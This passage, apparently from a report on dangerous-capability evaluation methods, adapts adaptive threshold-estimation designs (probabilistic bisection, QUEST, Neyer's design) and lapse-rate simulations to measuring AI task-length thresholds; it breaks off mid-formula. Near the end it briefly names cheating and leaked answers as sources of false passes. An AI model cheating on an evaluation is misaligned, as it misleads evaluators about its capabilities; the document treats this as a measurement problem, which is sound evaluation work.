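The tester can treat half of the scale as less likely instead of discarding it. Michael Horstein proposed this in 1963 for a communication problem that Emamjomeh-Zadeh, Kempe and Singhal (2017) describe in *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs*. A sender wants to transmit a number over a line that corrupts some of the bits, and can see the bits as they arrive. The receiver keeps a probability distribution over the number, and the sender always transmits whether the number lies above or below that distribution's median.

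For a tester, the number is the threshold and each noisy bit is a trial. The tester spreads probability over the places where the threshold could lie, runs a task at the median, and reweights both sides. If the task splits the probability exactly in half, the rule is

$$w_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} 2(1-q)\,w & \text{on the side the result points to} \\ 2q\,w & \text{on the other side} \end{cases}$$

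If the split is uneven, the tester multiplies the weights by $1-q$ and $q$ and then rescales them to sum to 1. The table shows four trials with $q=0.3$. The weights start equal, and each trial uses the available level closest to the median.

| Result | Under 15 min | 15–30 min | 30 min–1 h | 1–2 h | 2–4 h | 4–8 h | 8–16 h | Over 16 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
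| Pass at 2 h | 7.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Fail at 4 h | 10.7% | 10.7% | 10.7% | 10.7% | 25% | 10.7% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| Fail at 2 h | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 6.8% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Pass at 1 h | 9.4% | 9.4% | 9.4% | 21.9% | 21.9% | 9.4% | 9.4% | 9.4% |

After the failure at four hours, the median moves back to two hours, so the tester tries that level again, which plain bisection would never do. The final weight of each possible threshold depends only on how many results agree with it. A threshold between one and four hours contradicts one of the four results. Any other threshold contradicts two, so its weight is $0.3/0.7$ times as large. The tester ends with 44% of the probability between one and four hours.

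*Collaborative 20 Questions for Target Localization* (2013) reports that testing at the median is optimal for any finite number of questions if errors are equally likely in both directions. With a constant error rate, this rule shrinks the expected distance to the target exponentially, whereas the error of the best shrinking-step staircase falls only in proportion to one over the square root of the number of trials. This comparison overstates the advantage of testing at the median, because the error rate in a real evaluation rises towards 50% as tasks approach the threshold, and convergence is then no longer exponential.

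Marat Burnashev and Kamil Zigangirov put a limit on the number of trials in 1974. If the threshold has $n$ possible places and the tester accepts a probability $\delta$ of a wrong answer, a version of the method needs on average at most

$$\frac{1}{1-H(q)}\left(\log_2 n + \log_2\frac1\delta + \log_2\frac{1-q}{q}\right)$$

trials. Here $H(q) = -q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)$ is the entropy, and $1-H(q)$ is the most information, in bits, that one trial can carry. It is 0.53 bits for $q=0.1$ and 0.12 bits for $q=0.3$. With 16 places and 95% reliability, the limits are about 22 and 80 trials. Plain bisection is not much worse at this size. At $q=0.3$, a tester who ends each step as soon as the majority is certain needs about 86 trials on average instead of the full 116, and at $q=0.1$ the same shortcut needs only about 13. For a short evaluation, the better reasons to reweight are that an early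 mistake is reversible and that the tester can stop at any time with a statement of what remains uncertain.

The update can also handle one-sided noise. Suppose faults and bad luck make the system fail 30% of tasks below its threshold, while it passes only 2% of tasks above it. A pass multiplies the odds of a higher threshold by $0.70/0.02 = 35$, and a failure multiplies the odds of a lower one by $0.98/0.30 \approx 3.3$. One pass therefore cancels about three failures. A tester who gives the two results equal weight, as the symmetric rule does, will underestimate the system.

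The assumption that errors are independent is harder to drop. When $q=0.3$, five failures on the same task multiply the odds by $(7/3)^5$, or about 69, if the errors are independent, but only by 7/3 if the five attempts always come out alike. Faults can also be concentrated where they do the most harm, as when a token budget cuts off only the longest tasks. In the extreme case, an adversary chooses which answers to falsify. Emamjomeh-Zadeh and colleagues cite a proof that no method can find the target once the adversary may falsify a third of the answers. Random errors are tolerable at any rate below a half.

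### Success rates that are unknown but ordered

Probabilistic bisection requires the tester to know $q$. Karp and Kleinberg (2007), in *Noisy binary search and its applications*, assume only that the success rates are in order. They describe a row of $n$ coins whose unknown probabilities of landing heads satisfy $p_1 \le p_2 \le \dots \le p_n$. For an AI evaluation, each coin is a difficulty level and heads is a failure.

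The tester names a target rate $\tau$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. A correct answer is any pair of neighbouring levels whose failure rates lie on opposite sides of the target, or at least one of which comes within $\varepsilon$ of it. Karp and Kleinberg give methods that find such a pair with probability at least 3/4 on every possible set of ordered rates. The number of trials grows in proportion to

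$$\frac{\log n}{\varepsilon^2}$$

and they prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

Bisection with repeated trials at each level needs more trials overall. Telling a 60% level from a 50% one takes a number of trials proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, but each comparison still has a fixed chance of error, and the search makes about $\log n$ of them. To keep the whole search reliable, the tester has to lower the error probability of each comparison to about $1/\log n$, which multiplies the number of trials by $\log\log n$. Karp and Kleinberg avoid this extra factor with two methods. In one, the tester keeps weights on all the levels, much as in Horstein's scheme. In the other, the tester bisects but goes back and repeats an earlier comparison when later results suggest it was wrong.

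Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, worked out the constants. Their method starts with equal weights, tests at the median (for a 50% target), and multiplies the weights on the two sides by $1+2\varepsilon$ and $1-2\varepsilon$, as if every level's rate were exactly $\varepsilon$ away from the target. Real rates can be closer, and the weights may then shift among several acceptable levels without settling on one, so the level with the most weight at the end is not always a safe answer. Gretta and Price prove instead that a definite share of the levels visited are acceptable. The tester sorts the list of visits, picks a few candidates at regular intervals, and runs a smaller search among them.

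For small $\varepsilon$, the leading term in the number of trials is

$$\frac{2\,\tau(1-\tau)}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln n$$

Doubling the number of levels adds a fixed number of trials, about 34 for a 50% target with a tolerance of ten percentage points. Halving the tolerance quadruples the total. With 16 levels and the ten-point tolerance, the leading term is about 138 trials. A lower bound in the same paper implies that any method with 95% reliability needs about 90 trials on average in the worst case.

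These numbers rule out a guarantee of this kind from a handful of trials. The worst case is a very flat curve, on which the system passes 60% of tasks at every level up to some point and 40% beyond it. Few success curves are likely to look like that, but Gretta and Price note that their method does not exploit easier cases. The tolerance is also measured in percentage points, not task length. On the example curve, success rates between 40% and 60% cover tasks from about 1.5 to 2.6 hours. On a curve half as steep, the same guarantee covers tasks from about 1.1 to 3.5 hours.

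Methods with better theoretical guarantees do not save trials at the sizes AI testers work with, such as seven or 16 levels. In Gretta and Price's simulations with a ten-point tolerance, their method beat repeated bisection only above about 1,000 levels. At a billion levels, repeated bisection needed 2.3 times as many trials as their method. They estimate that the better of Karp and Kleinberg's two methods would beat repeated bisection only above $10^{10^{11}}$ levels. To do better with few trials, the tester has to assume something about the shape of the curve.

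### Placing trials with a success curve

A success curve tells the tester how surprising each result would be for every possible threshold. A system with an eight-hour threshold rarely fails a 15-minute task but often fails a four-hour one, so the two failures should not count equally. QUEST, which Andrew Watson and Denis Pelli published in 1983 for vision experiments, builds this into probabilistic bisection. It replaces the fixed error rate with the value of the curve:

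$$w_{\text{new}}(m) \;\propto\; w(m)\times\begin{cases} p(x;m) & \text{after a pass at level } x\\ 1-p(x;m) & \text{after a failure at level } x\end{cases}$$

Here $p(x;m)$ is the success rate at level $x$ if the midpoint is $m$. The experimenter fixes the slope, the guess rate and the lapse rate beforehand and starts from a prior distribution over thresholds that expresses what they expect. QUEST puts each trial at the currently most probable threshold.

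The four trials in the table above show the gain. They were a pass and a failure at two hours, a failure at four hours and a pass at one hour. If the slope is known to be $k=1$, there are no lapses and each gap has a candidate threshold in its middle, the weight between one and four hours rises from 44% to 64%. The weight above 16 hours falls from 9.4% to 0.6%, because a system that capable would hardly ever fail a two-hour task.

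The psi method, which Leonid Kontsevich and Christopher Tyler published in 1999, also treats the slope as unknown. It keeps a weight for every combination of midpoint and slope on a grid. Before each trial, a computer works out what the weights would become after a pass and after a failure at each available level, and measures how spread out they would be with the entropy $-\sum w\log w$. It then chooses the level with the lowest expected entropy:

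$$P(\text{pass at }x)\,H_{\text{pass}}(x) + P(\text{failure at }x)\,H_{\text{fail}}(x)$$

The calculation covers only the next trial. Estimating the threshold and estimating the slope require trials at different levels, so the method alternates between those levels depending on which estimate is more uncertain.

A later version, published by Nicolaas Prins in 2013, adds the lapse rate to the grid. This can drastically change how a single result should be interpreted. Suppose a system fails a 15-minute task. If lapses never happen, the failure multiplies the odds of a 30-minute threshold over an eight-hour one by 40. With a lapse rate of 10%, it multiplies them by about 3. When the lapse rate is unknown, the failure is also evidence that the rate is high. The experimenter can set the method to estimate the lapse rate in its own right, or only as far as it affects the threshold estimate. In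 the first case, the method uses some trials on very easy tasks, as ALINE did. In the second, it runs an easy task only when doubt about lapses is keeping the threshold uncertain.

### What one trial is worth

Fisher information measures how much a trial at a given level is expected to say about the threshold. The error variance of a good estimate is roughly 1 divided by the total information. For a curve with no lapses and a floor at zero, let $y$ be 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The log-likelihood of a result is

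$$\ell = y\ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)$$

Moving the midpoint by a small amount changes the success rate by $\partial p/\partial m = k\,p(1-p)$. The log-likelihood therefore changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial m} = \frac{y-p}{p(1-p)}\times k\,p(1-p) = k\,(y-p)$$

Fisher information is the variance of this quantity. Since $y$ has variance $p(1-p)$,

$$I = k^2\,p(1-p)$$

The information from one trial peaks at a success rate of 50%, where $p(1-p)$ is 0.25. At 90% it is 0.09, so one trial at 50% gives as much information as about 2.8 trials at 90%. At 95% the ratio is 5.3. Adaptive tests in education, which are based on item response theory, use the same calculation.

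It also shows how little an ideal design could improve on a staircase. On the example curve, eight trials exactly at the threshold give a total information of 2 and a standard error of 0.7 doublings, the benchmark that Oron's formula gave for the staircase. Trials in the long-run pattern of an up-and-down staircase give about 80% of that information, and trials spread evenly over the seven levels give 54%. A Bayesian design that placed every trial perfectly would therefore save a staircase user about one trial in five. Its larger advantages are that it makes big moves at the start of a test and uses every result at the end.

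Cost changes the best level. AISI modelled the tokens an agent needs as a power $a$ of the human time for the task, with $a$ between about 0.7 and 1.0. If a trial's cost follows that rule, the information per token is highest where

$$p = \frac12 + \frac{a\ln 2}{2k}$$

For $k=1$, this is a success rate of 74% to 85%. On the example curve, the tasks that give the most information per token take a human about 37 to 58 minutes, and they give 28% to 70% more per token than two-hour tasks. This gain depends on knowing the slope and the lapse rate, since a failure on an easier task could come from either. A tester who doesn't know them has less reason to move away from a 50% success rate.

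When the slope is also unknown, testing at one level is not enough. Many experimenters use a D-optimal design, which minimizes the joint uncertainty about the midpoint and spread. For a cumulative normal curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best two levels are about $1.14\sigma$ on either side of the midpoint (Neyer, *Comparison of the Neyer D-Optimal and 3pod Sensitivity Test Designs*). With $N$ trials split between them, the error variances approach $\sigma^2/(0.392N)$ for the midpoint and $\sigma^2/(0.507N)$ for the spread. Placing all $N$ trials at the midpoint would give a midpoint variance of $\sigma^2/(0.637N)$, so the two-level design provides 38% less information about the midpoint. On the example curve, the two D-optimal levels are 41 minutes and 5.8 hours, where the system passes 82% and 18% of tasks.

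An unknown floor leaves fewer trials for each dose level. *D-optimal Approximate Design for Binary Regression and Quantal Response in Toxicology Studies* (2022) considers the case in which some subjects respond even without a dose, and finds that a three-level D-optimal design puts a third of the trials at each level, or three per level if there are nine trials.

### Why the slope needs overlap

All these variance formulas describe what happens with many trials. With few, the best-fitting slope may not exist. Suppose a system passes tasks of 30 minutes, one hour and two hours and fails tasks of four and eight hours. A curve that drops from 100% to 0% anywhere between two and four hours predicts all five results with certainty. Making the slope steeper therefore always improves the fit, and the fitted slope grows without bound. The midpoint can be anywhere between two and four hours.

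The fit has a unique answer only if some pass occurs at a harder level than some failure. Mervyn Silvapulle proved the general condition in 1981, and Roediger's *A Picture's Worth a Thousand Words* (2020) works out the smallest sets of results that satisfy it. On a single scale of difficulty, three trials can be enough, for example a failure at one hour, a pass at two hours and a failure at four. Another minimal set has four trials, with a pass and a failure at each of two levels.

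Mixed results at only one level are not enough to set an upper limit on the slope. In the eight-trial staircase described earlier, the hardest pass and the easiest failure were both at two hours, where the system passed two of three trials. The best fit is a vertical drop at two hours, with a success rate of exactly two thirds at that point. The eight trials still locate the threshold fairly well.

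Standard software may still report a slope and an error bar for such data, but neither is meaningful. A prior on the slope keeps the estimate finite, but the prior then largely determines the estimate. This matters most for a tester who wants the 80% threshold but has run most trials near the 50% threshold, because extrapolating from one to the other requires the slope.

Overlap also doesn't prove that the slope is right. If a broken tool makes the system fail a 30-minute task when it has succeeded on longer ones, that failure satisfies the overlap condition but makes the fitted curve much too shallow. Testers should therefore read the transcript of the failure that creates the overlap before fitting a curve.

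### Designs that look for overlap first

Barry Neyer's 1994 design and 3pod, the three-phase design that Jeff Wu and Yubin Tian published in 2014, both come from explosives testing. In both, the tester starts with a guessed range for the midpoint and a guess $\sigma_g$ at the spread, the standard deviation of the curve, then looks for overlap before refining the estimates. The table describes the stages in terms of difficulty, following Neyer's account.

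| Stage | Neyer's design | 3pod |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain a pass and a failure | One level at a time, with a range that widens exponentially | Two levels chosen in advance, then outward in equal steps of $1.5\,\sigma_g$ |
| Narrow the gap between them | Midpoint of the gap, until it is no wider than $\sigma_g$ | Most likely threshold given $\sigma_g$, until the gap is below $1.5\,\sigma_g$ |
| Obtain overlap | D-optimal level for $\sigma_g$; if no overlap, cut $\sigma_g$ to 80% and return to the gap | Levels $0.3\,\sigma_g$ outside the gap; if no overlap, cut $\sigma_g$ to two thirds and return to the gap |
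| Strengthen the overlap | No such stage | One or two trials around the middle of the overlap |
| Refine | D-optimal levels for the fitted curve | D-optimal levels, then levels at the target success rate |

Suppose an AI tester follows Neyer's design with a guessed range of 15 minutes to 16 hours and a guessed spread of one doubling. The system passes the first trial, in the middle of the range at two hours, and fails the next at eight hours. It fails again at four hours, the midpoint of that gap. The remaining gap is one doubling wide, so the next trials are on either side of it, where an unexpected result would make the passes and failures overlap. The D-optimal levels for a midpoint of 2.8 hours are about 1.3 and 6.2 hours. If the tester rounds the easier level to one hour and the system fails there, the results overlap because it has already passed at two hours. If it passes, the guessed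 spread is reduced to 0.8 doublings and the next task is about 2.8 hours long.

The example shows two obstacles to using these designs in AI evaluations. Both designs require tasks at whatever difficulty the calculation produces, as the shrinking steps of Robbins and Monro do, and the tester may not have such tasks. Both also require some tasks that are too hard for the system. If the system passes every available task, neither design can move past its first stage, and the results give only a lower bound on the threshold.

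Neyer's design and 3pod differ more in their stages than in their results. Wu and Tian reported that Neyer's design often failed to produce overlap, but Neyer replies that they simulated a different algorithm, perhaps because of a confusing sentence in his original paper. In his own simulations of 4,000 runs per condition, 3pod reached overlap slightly more often under most conditions. His design did much better when the guessed range was far from the truth, because it widens the search exponentially. He found no design best by every measure. Neyer sells software that implements his method, so an independent comparison carries more weight than his own.

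In *Ballistic Resistance Testing Techniques*, Johnson, Freeman and colleagues compared seven designs for the US Department of Defense, whose armour tests almost always use fewer than 20 shots. They simulated each design with 20 or 40 shots and deliberately wrong starting guesses. The guessed midpoint could be two standard deviations too high or too low, and the guessed spread ranged from a third of the true value to three times it. Neyer's design and 3pod appeared the most robust. Wrong guesses hurt the up-and-down staircase and the rule that counts consecutive results more. When the guessed spread was twice the true one, the counting rule's steps were too large to find the velocity that pierces armour 10% of the time. Two variants of Robbins and Monro's method were the least biased for the 10% point but the most biased for the 50% point.

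*Sequential LND sensitivity test for binary response data* reports that Langlie's test, a bisection-like method from the early 1960s, reaches overlap more readily than Neyer's, but Neyer's gives more precise estimates. A hybrid may do better than either, since replacing the first part of Neyer's test with Langlie's improved on both in the paper's simulations.

### When the prior or the slope is wrong

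In a short evaluation, a confident prior can outweigh the data. A prior with a standard deviation of one doubling contains as much information as four trials at the threshold of the example curve. Suppose it is centred on 15 minutes and the true threshold is two hours, three doublings higher. After eight well-placed trials, the prior has about a third of the weight, and the estimate is about one hour. With a standard deviation of two doublings, the prior is equivalent to only one trial, and the estimate is about 95 minutes. The actual errors are likely to be larger, because a design that starts too low uses its first trials on easy tasks that provide little information.

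For dangerous capabilities, setting the prior too low is more harmful than setting it too high. Testers could easily set it too low by centring it on the previous model's threshold. A wide prior has little downside, and the tester can repeat the analysis with a different prior to see whether the conclusion changes. But reanalysis cannot change where the trials were placed. If every trial was on short tasks, no choice of prior will show how the system does on long ones.

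Assuming the wrong slope changes how far the estimate moves after each trial. After $n$ trials near the threshold, a QUEST-like method shifts its estimate by about $0.5/(bn)$ after the next result, where $b$ is the assumed steepness. Levitt's best step for a shrinking staircase has the same formula, but with the true steepness. Assuming a curve twice as steep as the real one therefore halves the steps, which by Levitt's figures is a worse mistake than doubling them. It also halves the reported error bar. A tester who has to fix the slope in advance should err on the shallow side.

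A design of this kind can eventually converge to the right threshold even if it assumes the wrong curve. *Adaptive Designs for Stochastic Root-Finding* (Joseph, Tian and Wu, 2007) cites a proof that this happens, whatever the shape of the real curve, if each trial is run at the level where the fitted curve predicts the target success rate. The paper adds that this method performs much better than Robbins and Monro's when the assumed curve is a good approximation, but may lose its efficiency when it is not.

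That guarantee covers only the success rate at which the trials take place. It does not cover a tester who runs every trial near 50% and calculates the 80% threshold from an assumed slope. On the example curve, the 80% threshold is 46 minutes. Assuming a slope of $k=2$ instead of 1 puts it at 74 minutes, and more trials at two hours will never correct this. Fitting the slope can leave an error in the same direction. Neyer found that fitted spreads tend to be too small in short tests, which makes the curve too steep and the 80% threshold too high. A tester who needs the 80% threshold should run some of the trials there.

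## Simulation studies with few trials and lapses

Most error formulas for sequential designs are accurate only for long tests, so researchers use simulations to see how a design performs in a short one. They choose a success curve, so they know the true threshold, and have a computer draw passes and failures from that curve. They run the design thousands of times this way and measure how far its estimates fall from the true threshold.

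### Three designs on six curves

Christensen and Novik compared three designs for explosives testing, with 30 or 100 trials per test and 10,000 simulated tests per condition. The designs were the up-and-down rule, the biased coin, and a variant of Robbins and Monro's shrinking steps that V. Roshan Joseph published in 2004. Robbins and Monro subtract the same target rate from every result, which works badly for targets far from 50%, so Joseph subtracts a number that changes from trial to trial. Christensen and Novik used each design to estimate the levels with reaction rates of 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% on six curves. These included the normal, the logistic, a lopsided curve, and the Cauchy, whose long tails make surprising results fairly common even far from the midpoint.

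After 30 trials, the coin and Joseph's variant had similar errors. The up-and-down rule did much worse overall, even when the true curve was normal, as its analysis assumed. This is probably because its trials gather around the 50% point, so the outer levels have to be estimated from a fitted slope. Christensen and Novik also analysed the designs differently, fitting a normal curve to the up-and-down results but using centred isotonic regression for the coin. Ordinary isotonic regression leaves a flat stretch in the estimated curve where it pools two levels. The centred version puts the pooled rate at a single point between the two levels, so the curve keeps sloping.

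After 30 trials, the 90% intervals from all three designs in most cases contained the true value less than 90% of the time, although the coin design's did well at the 50% point. Joseph's variant gave the narrowest intervals, but after 100 trials they were the least reliable on every curve except the normal one, because they depend on an assumed steepness. Christensen and Novik therefore recommend about 100 trials for anyone who needs a reliable interval. If the shape of the curve is unknown, they prefer the coin design with centred isotonic regression. If the curve is probably close to normal, they would still use centred isotonic regression for the estimate, but take the interval from Fieller's theorem, which treats the threshold as a ratio of two fitted numbers.

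The up-and-down rule and the coin both started exactly at the true threshold, which no tester can arrange, while Joseph's variant started at a random level. The comparison therefore leaves out the trials needed to get near the threshold. This matters in short tests, since an AI tester with eight trials may use half of them getting there.

### The limiting stimulus

Christensen and Novik want these designs to replace the United Nations tests described earlier, which report a "limiting stimulus". The recommended tests define this as the weakest level that caused an explosion, but the UN's other tests of this kind define it as the level below, where no trial caused one. In the simulations, changing only this definition changed the distribution of results.

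In their experiments with PETN, a common military explosive, the choice of friction loads changed the classification. With the standard loads, the sample exploded at 360, 240, 160 and 120 newtons, then once in two trials at 80, and not at all in six trials at 60. The limiting load was therefore 80 newtons. Under the UN manual, a material is sensitive only if its limiting load is below 80, so the sample counted as insensitive. With all the intermediate loads included, the same material had a limiting load of 48 newtons and counted as sensitive.

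The result of a test with six trials per level corresponds to no fixed reaction rate, so nobody can put a meaningful confidence interval around it. Many researchers read it as the stimulus that causes an explosion one time in six. But at that stimulus, the chance of six trials without an explosion is $(5/6)^6$, or 33%, so the test would continue to a weaker stimulus two times out of three. Whether the test reaches that stimulus at all depends on how many stronger levels it has to pass through first. The procedure also doesn't save many trials, averaging 15 with the standard loads and 37 with the intermediate ones, compared with 30 for NATO's up-and-down test.

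Christensen and Novik used the biased coin method to estimate the load at which PETN explodes 10% of the time. Thirty trials with coarse steps gave an estimate of 59 newtons, with a 90% interval from 23 to 62. Fifty trials with finer steps gave 38 newtons, with an interval from 19 to 62. The two estimates are far apart, but the wide intervals show that neither is precise.

### Reversals, all trials and pairs

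Oron's simulations cover somewhat shorter tests. He simulated the rule that moves up after two passes in a row, with 2,000 runs on each of three curves, and compared averaging only the reversals with averaging every trial from the first reversal onwards. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in levels, calculated from the biases and standard deviations he reports.

| Curve | Trials | Reversals only | All trials |
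|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, favourable case | 20 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| | 40 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Logistic, target far above the start | 20 | 1.21 | 1.17 |
| | 40 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Exponential (lopsided) | 20 | 1.26 | 1.21 |
| | 40 | 1.05 | 1.01 |

Averaging all trials was better in five of the six cases. In the sixth, the upward bias of the reversals happened to cancel some of the downward bias from a low start. The differences were small, and doubling the number of trials helped more than changing the averaging method did.

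Christensen and Novik preferred the coin, but they did not test the rule that counts successes. On the same three curves, the coin's mean squared error was 27% to 41% higher than the counting rule's when Oron averaged levels, but only 1% to 11% higher with centred isotonic regression. A tester who follows Christensen and Novik's advice therefore loses little, though the counting rule is still slightly better and needs no coin. Centring reduces error more, since ordinary isotonic regression had a mean squared error 15% to 32% higher than the centred version.

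He also simulated running trials in groups of two, moving up if both passed and down otherwise, with 18 or 32 trials in total. With centred isotonic regression, the mean squared error was between 7% lower and 2% higher than with the rule that requires two passes in a row. AI testers who run trials side by side may therefore lose little accuracy.

The simulations also help with two choices that the theory left open. For the up-and-down rule on a normal curve with 30 trials, steps of about half the curve's standard deviation gave the best mix of accuracy and robustness. This is half the step size the literature usually recommends, and equals 0.9 doublings on the earlier example curve. When the threshold is near the end of the scale, recording levels as if the scale continued worked less well than Oron had hoped, because it made the average more variable, which could outweigh the reduction in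 bias. For a system that passes many of the hardest tasks, he would estimate the threshold from pass rates instead.

His intervals were more reliable than Christensen and Novik's. In up-and-down tests with 15 trials, 90% bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the data, contained the true value only 70% to 74% of the time. When he widened the intervals to allow for the random number of trials at each level, they contained it 90% to 92% of the time. Christensen and Novik tried more extreme targets and longer-tailed curves, which may explain why their results at 30 trials were worse. Neither study simulated a test as short as eight trials.

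### How lapses move the target

Simulations often set the lapse rate to zero to limit their complexity, as *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* notes. The design comparisons above also do this, so for an AI evaluation they correspond to a test with perfect elicitation.

A short calculation shows how much this can matter. It is an illustration with an assumed curve, not an estimate for any real system. Let $L$ be the lapse rate and suppose that every lapse produces a failure. The tester then sees a success rate of $(1-L)\,p(x)$ instead of $p(x)$, and a staircase that aims for a rate $\tau$ settles where

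$$p(x) = \frac{\tau}{1-L}$$

On a logistic curve with slope $k$, a task with success rate $p$ lies $\frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ doublings below the midpoint. This example uses $k=0.6$ per doubling, a midpoint of two hours and $L=0.2$.

For the 50% threshold, the staircase settles where the true success rate is $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$. That point is $\ln(0.625/0.375)/0.6 = 0.85$ doublings below the midpoint. The estimate is too low by a factor of $2^{0.85}$, or about 1.8, so the tester reports 67 minutes instead of two hours.

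The rule that requires three passes in a row targets a 79.4% success rate. It should settle $\ln(0.794/0.206)/0.6 = 2.25$ doublings below the midpoint, at 25 minutes. With lapses, the true success rate has to reach $0.794/0.8 = 0.992$, which happens only 8.06 doublings below the midpoint. This shift of 5.81 doublings, a factor of about 56, moves the target to tasks that take a person 27 seconds. On a scale that starts at 15 minutes, the staircase would stay near the easiest tasks.

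The general formula for the factor is

$$\left(\frac{1-\tau}{1-L-\tau}\right)^{\ln 2/k}$$

The denominator is the distance between the ceiling of the observed curve and the target, so the error grows without limit as that distance approaches zero.

| Lapse rate | 50% target | 70.7% target (two in a row) | 79.4% target (three in a row) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
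| 15% | 1.5 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 1.8 | 3.8 | 56 |
| 25% | 2.2 | 9.2 | out of reach |

Lapses lower the estimates less when the curve is steeper. With $k=1$, a lapse rate of 20% lowers the 50% estimate by a factor of 1.4 and the three-in-a-row estimate, which targets about 80%, by a factor of 11. A tester who suspects lapses but can't measure them should therefore prefer the 50% threshold, even if the 80% threshold is closer to what the developer wants to know.

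### Early lapses

The formula describes a long test, but in a short one the timing of a lapse also matters. Suppose the system in the earlier eight-trial staircase lapses on its first task, at 30 minutes. The tester moves down to 15 minutes, and the system passes and returns to 30 minutes on trial 3, so the lapse has used up two trials. Under the three-in-a-row rule, the system would need three passes at 15 minutes and would return only on trial 5, so the lapse would have used up four of the eight trials.

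The early failure can also distort the estimate. The original example averaged the levels from the first failure onwards and gave 2.2 hours. If the lapse delays the same later results by two trials, the average starts at the lapse and includes the whole climb from 15 minutes, so the estimate falls to about 1.3 hours. Averaging from the third reversal, which Oron suggested for other reasons, leaves out the climb and gives 2.5 hours.

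Researchers who test children have studied lapses because children's attention wanders. Manning, Jones and colleagues (2018), in *Psychophysics with children*, simulated a child judging which of two patterns of dots moved faster. The smallest difference the simulated child could reliably detect was 0.97 degrees per second. On a lapse, the child answered at random and was right half the time, so a 40% lapse rate meant failing 20% of the easiest trials. Lapses raised the estimated threshold. The researchers ran each method of estimating the threshold 2,000 times at each of nine lapse rates from 0 to 40%.

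The threshold estimates depended heavily on how they were calculated. The staircase and QUEST, the Bayesian method with a fixed slope, each used 64 adaptive trials and 16 very easy ones. With no lapses, QUEST's own estimate was 0.19 degrees per second above the one from a curve fitted afterwards to the same data. At a 40% lapse rate, the gap was 2.57, more than twice the true threshold. For the staircase, the gap between the average of the reversals and the fitted curve grew from 0.06 to 0.56. The thresholds from the fitted curves changed much less. They rose by 0.18 to 0.26, about a fifth to a quarter of the true value, when the lapse rate increased from 0 to 25%.

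The fitted curves did better even when the fit assumed no lapses. Manning and colleagues suggest this is because the fit can adjust the slope. The results slightly overstate how well the fits performed, because the simulation discarded estimates that fell outside the tested range or came from curves sloping the wrong way. For the staircase, this removed 6% of fits when there were no lapses and 17% at the highest lapse rate.

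An AI tester can borrow the approach by letting a staircase choose the tasks and then fitting one curve to all the results. With eight trials, the fit may not exist, because the passes and failures may not overlap in difficulty. Even if it exists, it will be rough. Jones, Kalwarowsky and colleagues (2015) say in *Optimizing the rapid measurement of detection thresholds in infants* that an accurate full curve typically takes hundreds of trials, which is impracticable with infants. That many trials would also be too expensive for many AI evaluations.

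### Fitting the lapse rate or fixing it

A single lapse can distort a fitted curve even in a large data set. *The psychometric function I* (Wichmann and Hill, 2001) gives an example with six levels and 50 trials at each. At the easiest level, the observer gets every trial right except the last, which is missed because of a blink. If the fit assumes no lapses, that one error cuts the estimated slope almost in half, from 1.045 to 0.560. If the fit allows a small lapse rate, the slope barely changes.

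This happens because the fit heavily penalizes results that the curve predicts are very unlikely. If a curve predicts 99.99% success on an easy task, a failure there has a predicted probability of one in 10,000. Making the whole curve shallower raises that probability, which improves the overall fit even though the curve matches the other results less well.

Wichmann and Hill simulated 2,000 data sets for each combination of seven arrangements of levels, four test lengths from 120 to 960 trials, and lapse rates from 0 to 5%. The simulated observers chose between two options, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time. When the fit assumed no lapses, it underestimated the slope by up to 30% and misplaced the threshold by up to 8% of the range of levels. The bias was largest for arrangements that included very easy trials. Adding trials did not reduce the bias but narrowed the 95% interval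 around the wrong value, so with 960 trials the true value was often outside the interval.

Assuming a small fixed lapse rate gave acceptable estimates only when the assumed rate was within about one percentage point of the true one. One of the two researchers had found rates from 0 to 5% in fits to a single observer. Wichmann and Hill therefore recommend fitting the rate, with an upper limit of 6%. In their simulations, this gave essentially unbiased thresholds and slopes from 480 trials upwards, but 120 trials were too few for some arrangements. The fitted lapse rate was a poor estimate of the true one, as Treutwein and Strasburger had also found in *Fitting the psychometric function*. Wichmann and Hill accepted this because they wanted the lapse rate only to protect the threshold and slope estimates.

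In *The Psychometric Function and the Lapse Rate* (2012), Nicolaas Prins tried to reproduce the "essentially unbiased" result and could not. Prins found systematic biases in both the threshold and the slope, especially when an adaptive method had chosen the levels. Such a method runs few trials on very easy tasks, so the data contain almost no information about lapses. Fitting the lapse rate afterwards leaves the bias in place and can make it worse. The developers of the Palamedes Toolbox, software for fitting these curves, give the same warning about any data with few or no trials near the ceiling.

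This disagreement matters for AI evaluations because staircases and Bayesian designs are adaptive. Fitting the lapse rate works only if the tester has run some very easy tasks, as Prins's own Bayesian method does when needed. He also proposes fitting several data sets together with one shared lapse rate, to estimate that rate more reliably. An AI tester could do this for several models that run on the same tools and scaffolding, if the faults come from the setup rather than the models. If some models refuse tasks and others do not, a shared rate would be wrong for both groups.

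The 6% limit would also need to change. Wichmann and Hill regard a higher lapse rate as a sign that the experiment went wrong or that the observer needs encouragement or replacement. Someone testing an AI system cannot replace it, and broken tools and refusals can easily spoil more than 6% of trials. If the true rate is 20%, a tester who fits the data with a 6% limit will still mistake most of the lapses for a lack of ability. The tester could raise the limit, but with few trials it is then hard to distinguish a capable system with many lapses from a weaker one with none. Repairing the faults and rerunning the trials is better than using either limit.

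### False successes

Cheating, leaked answers and lucky guesses cause the opposite error. If a fraction $\gamma$ of the trials that the system should fail come out as passes, the observed success rate is $p + \gamma(1-p)$. On a logistic curve, a staircase aiming for $\tau$ then overestimates the threshold by a factor of

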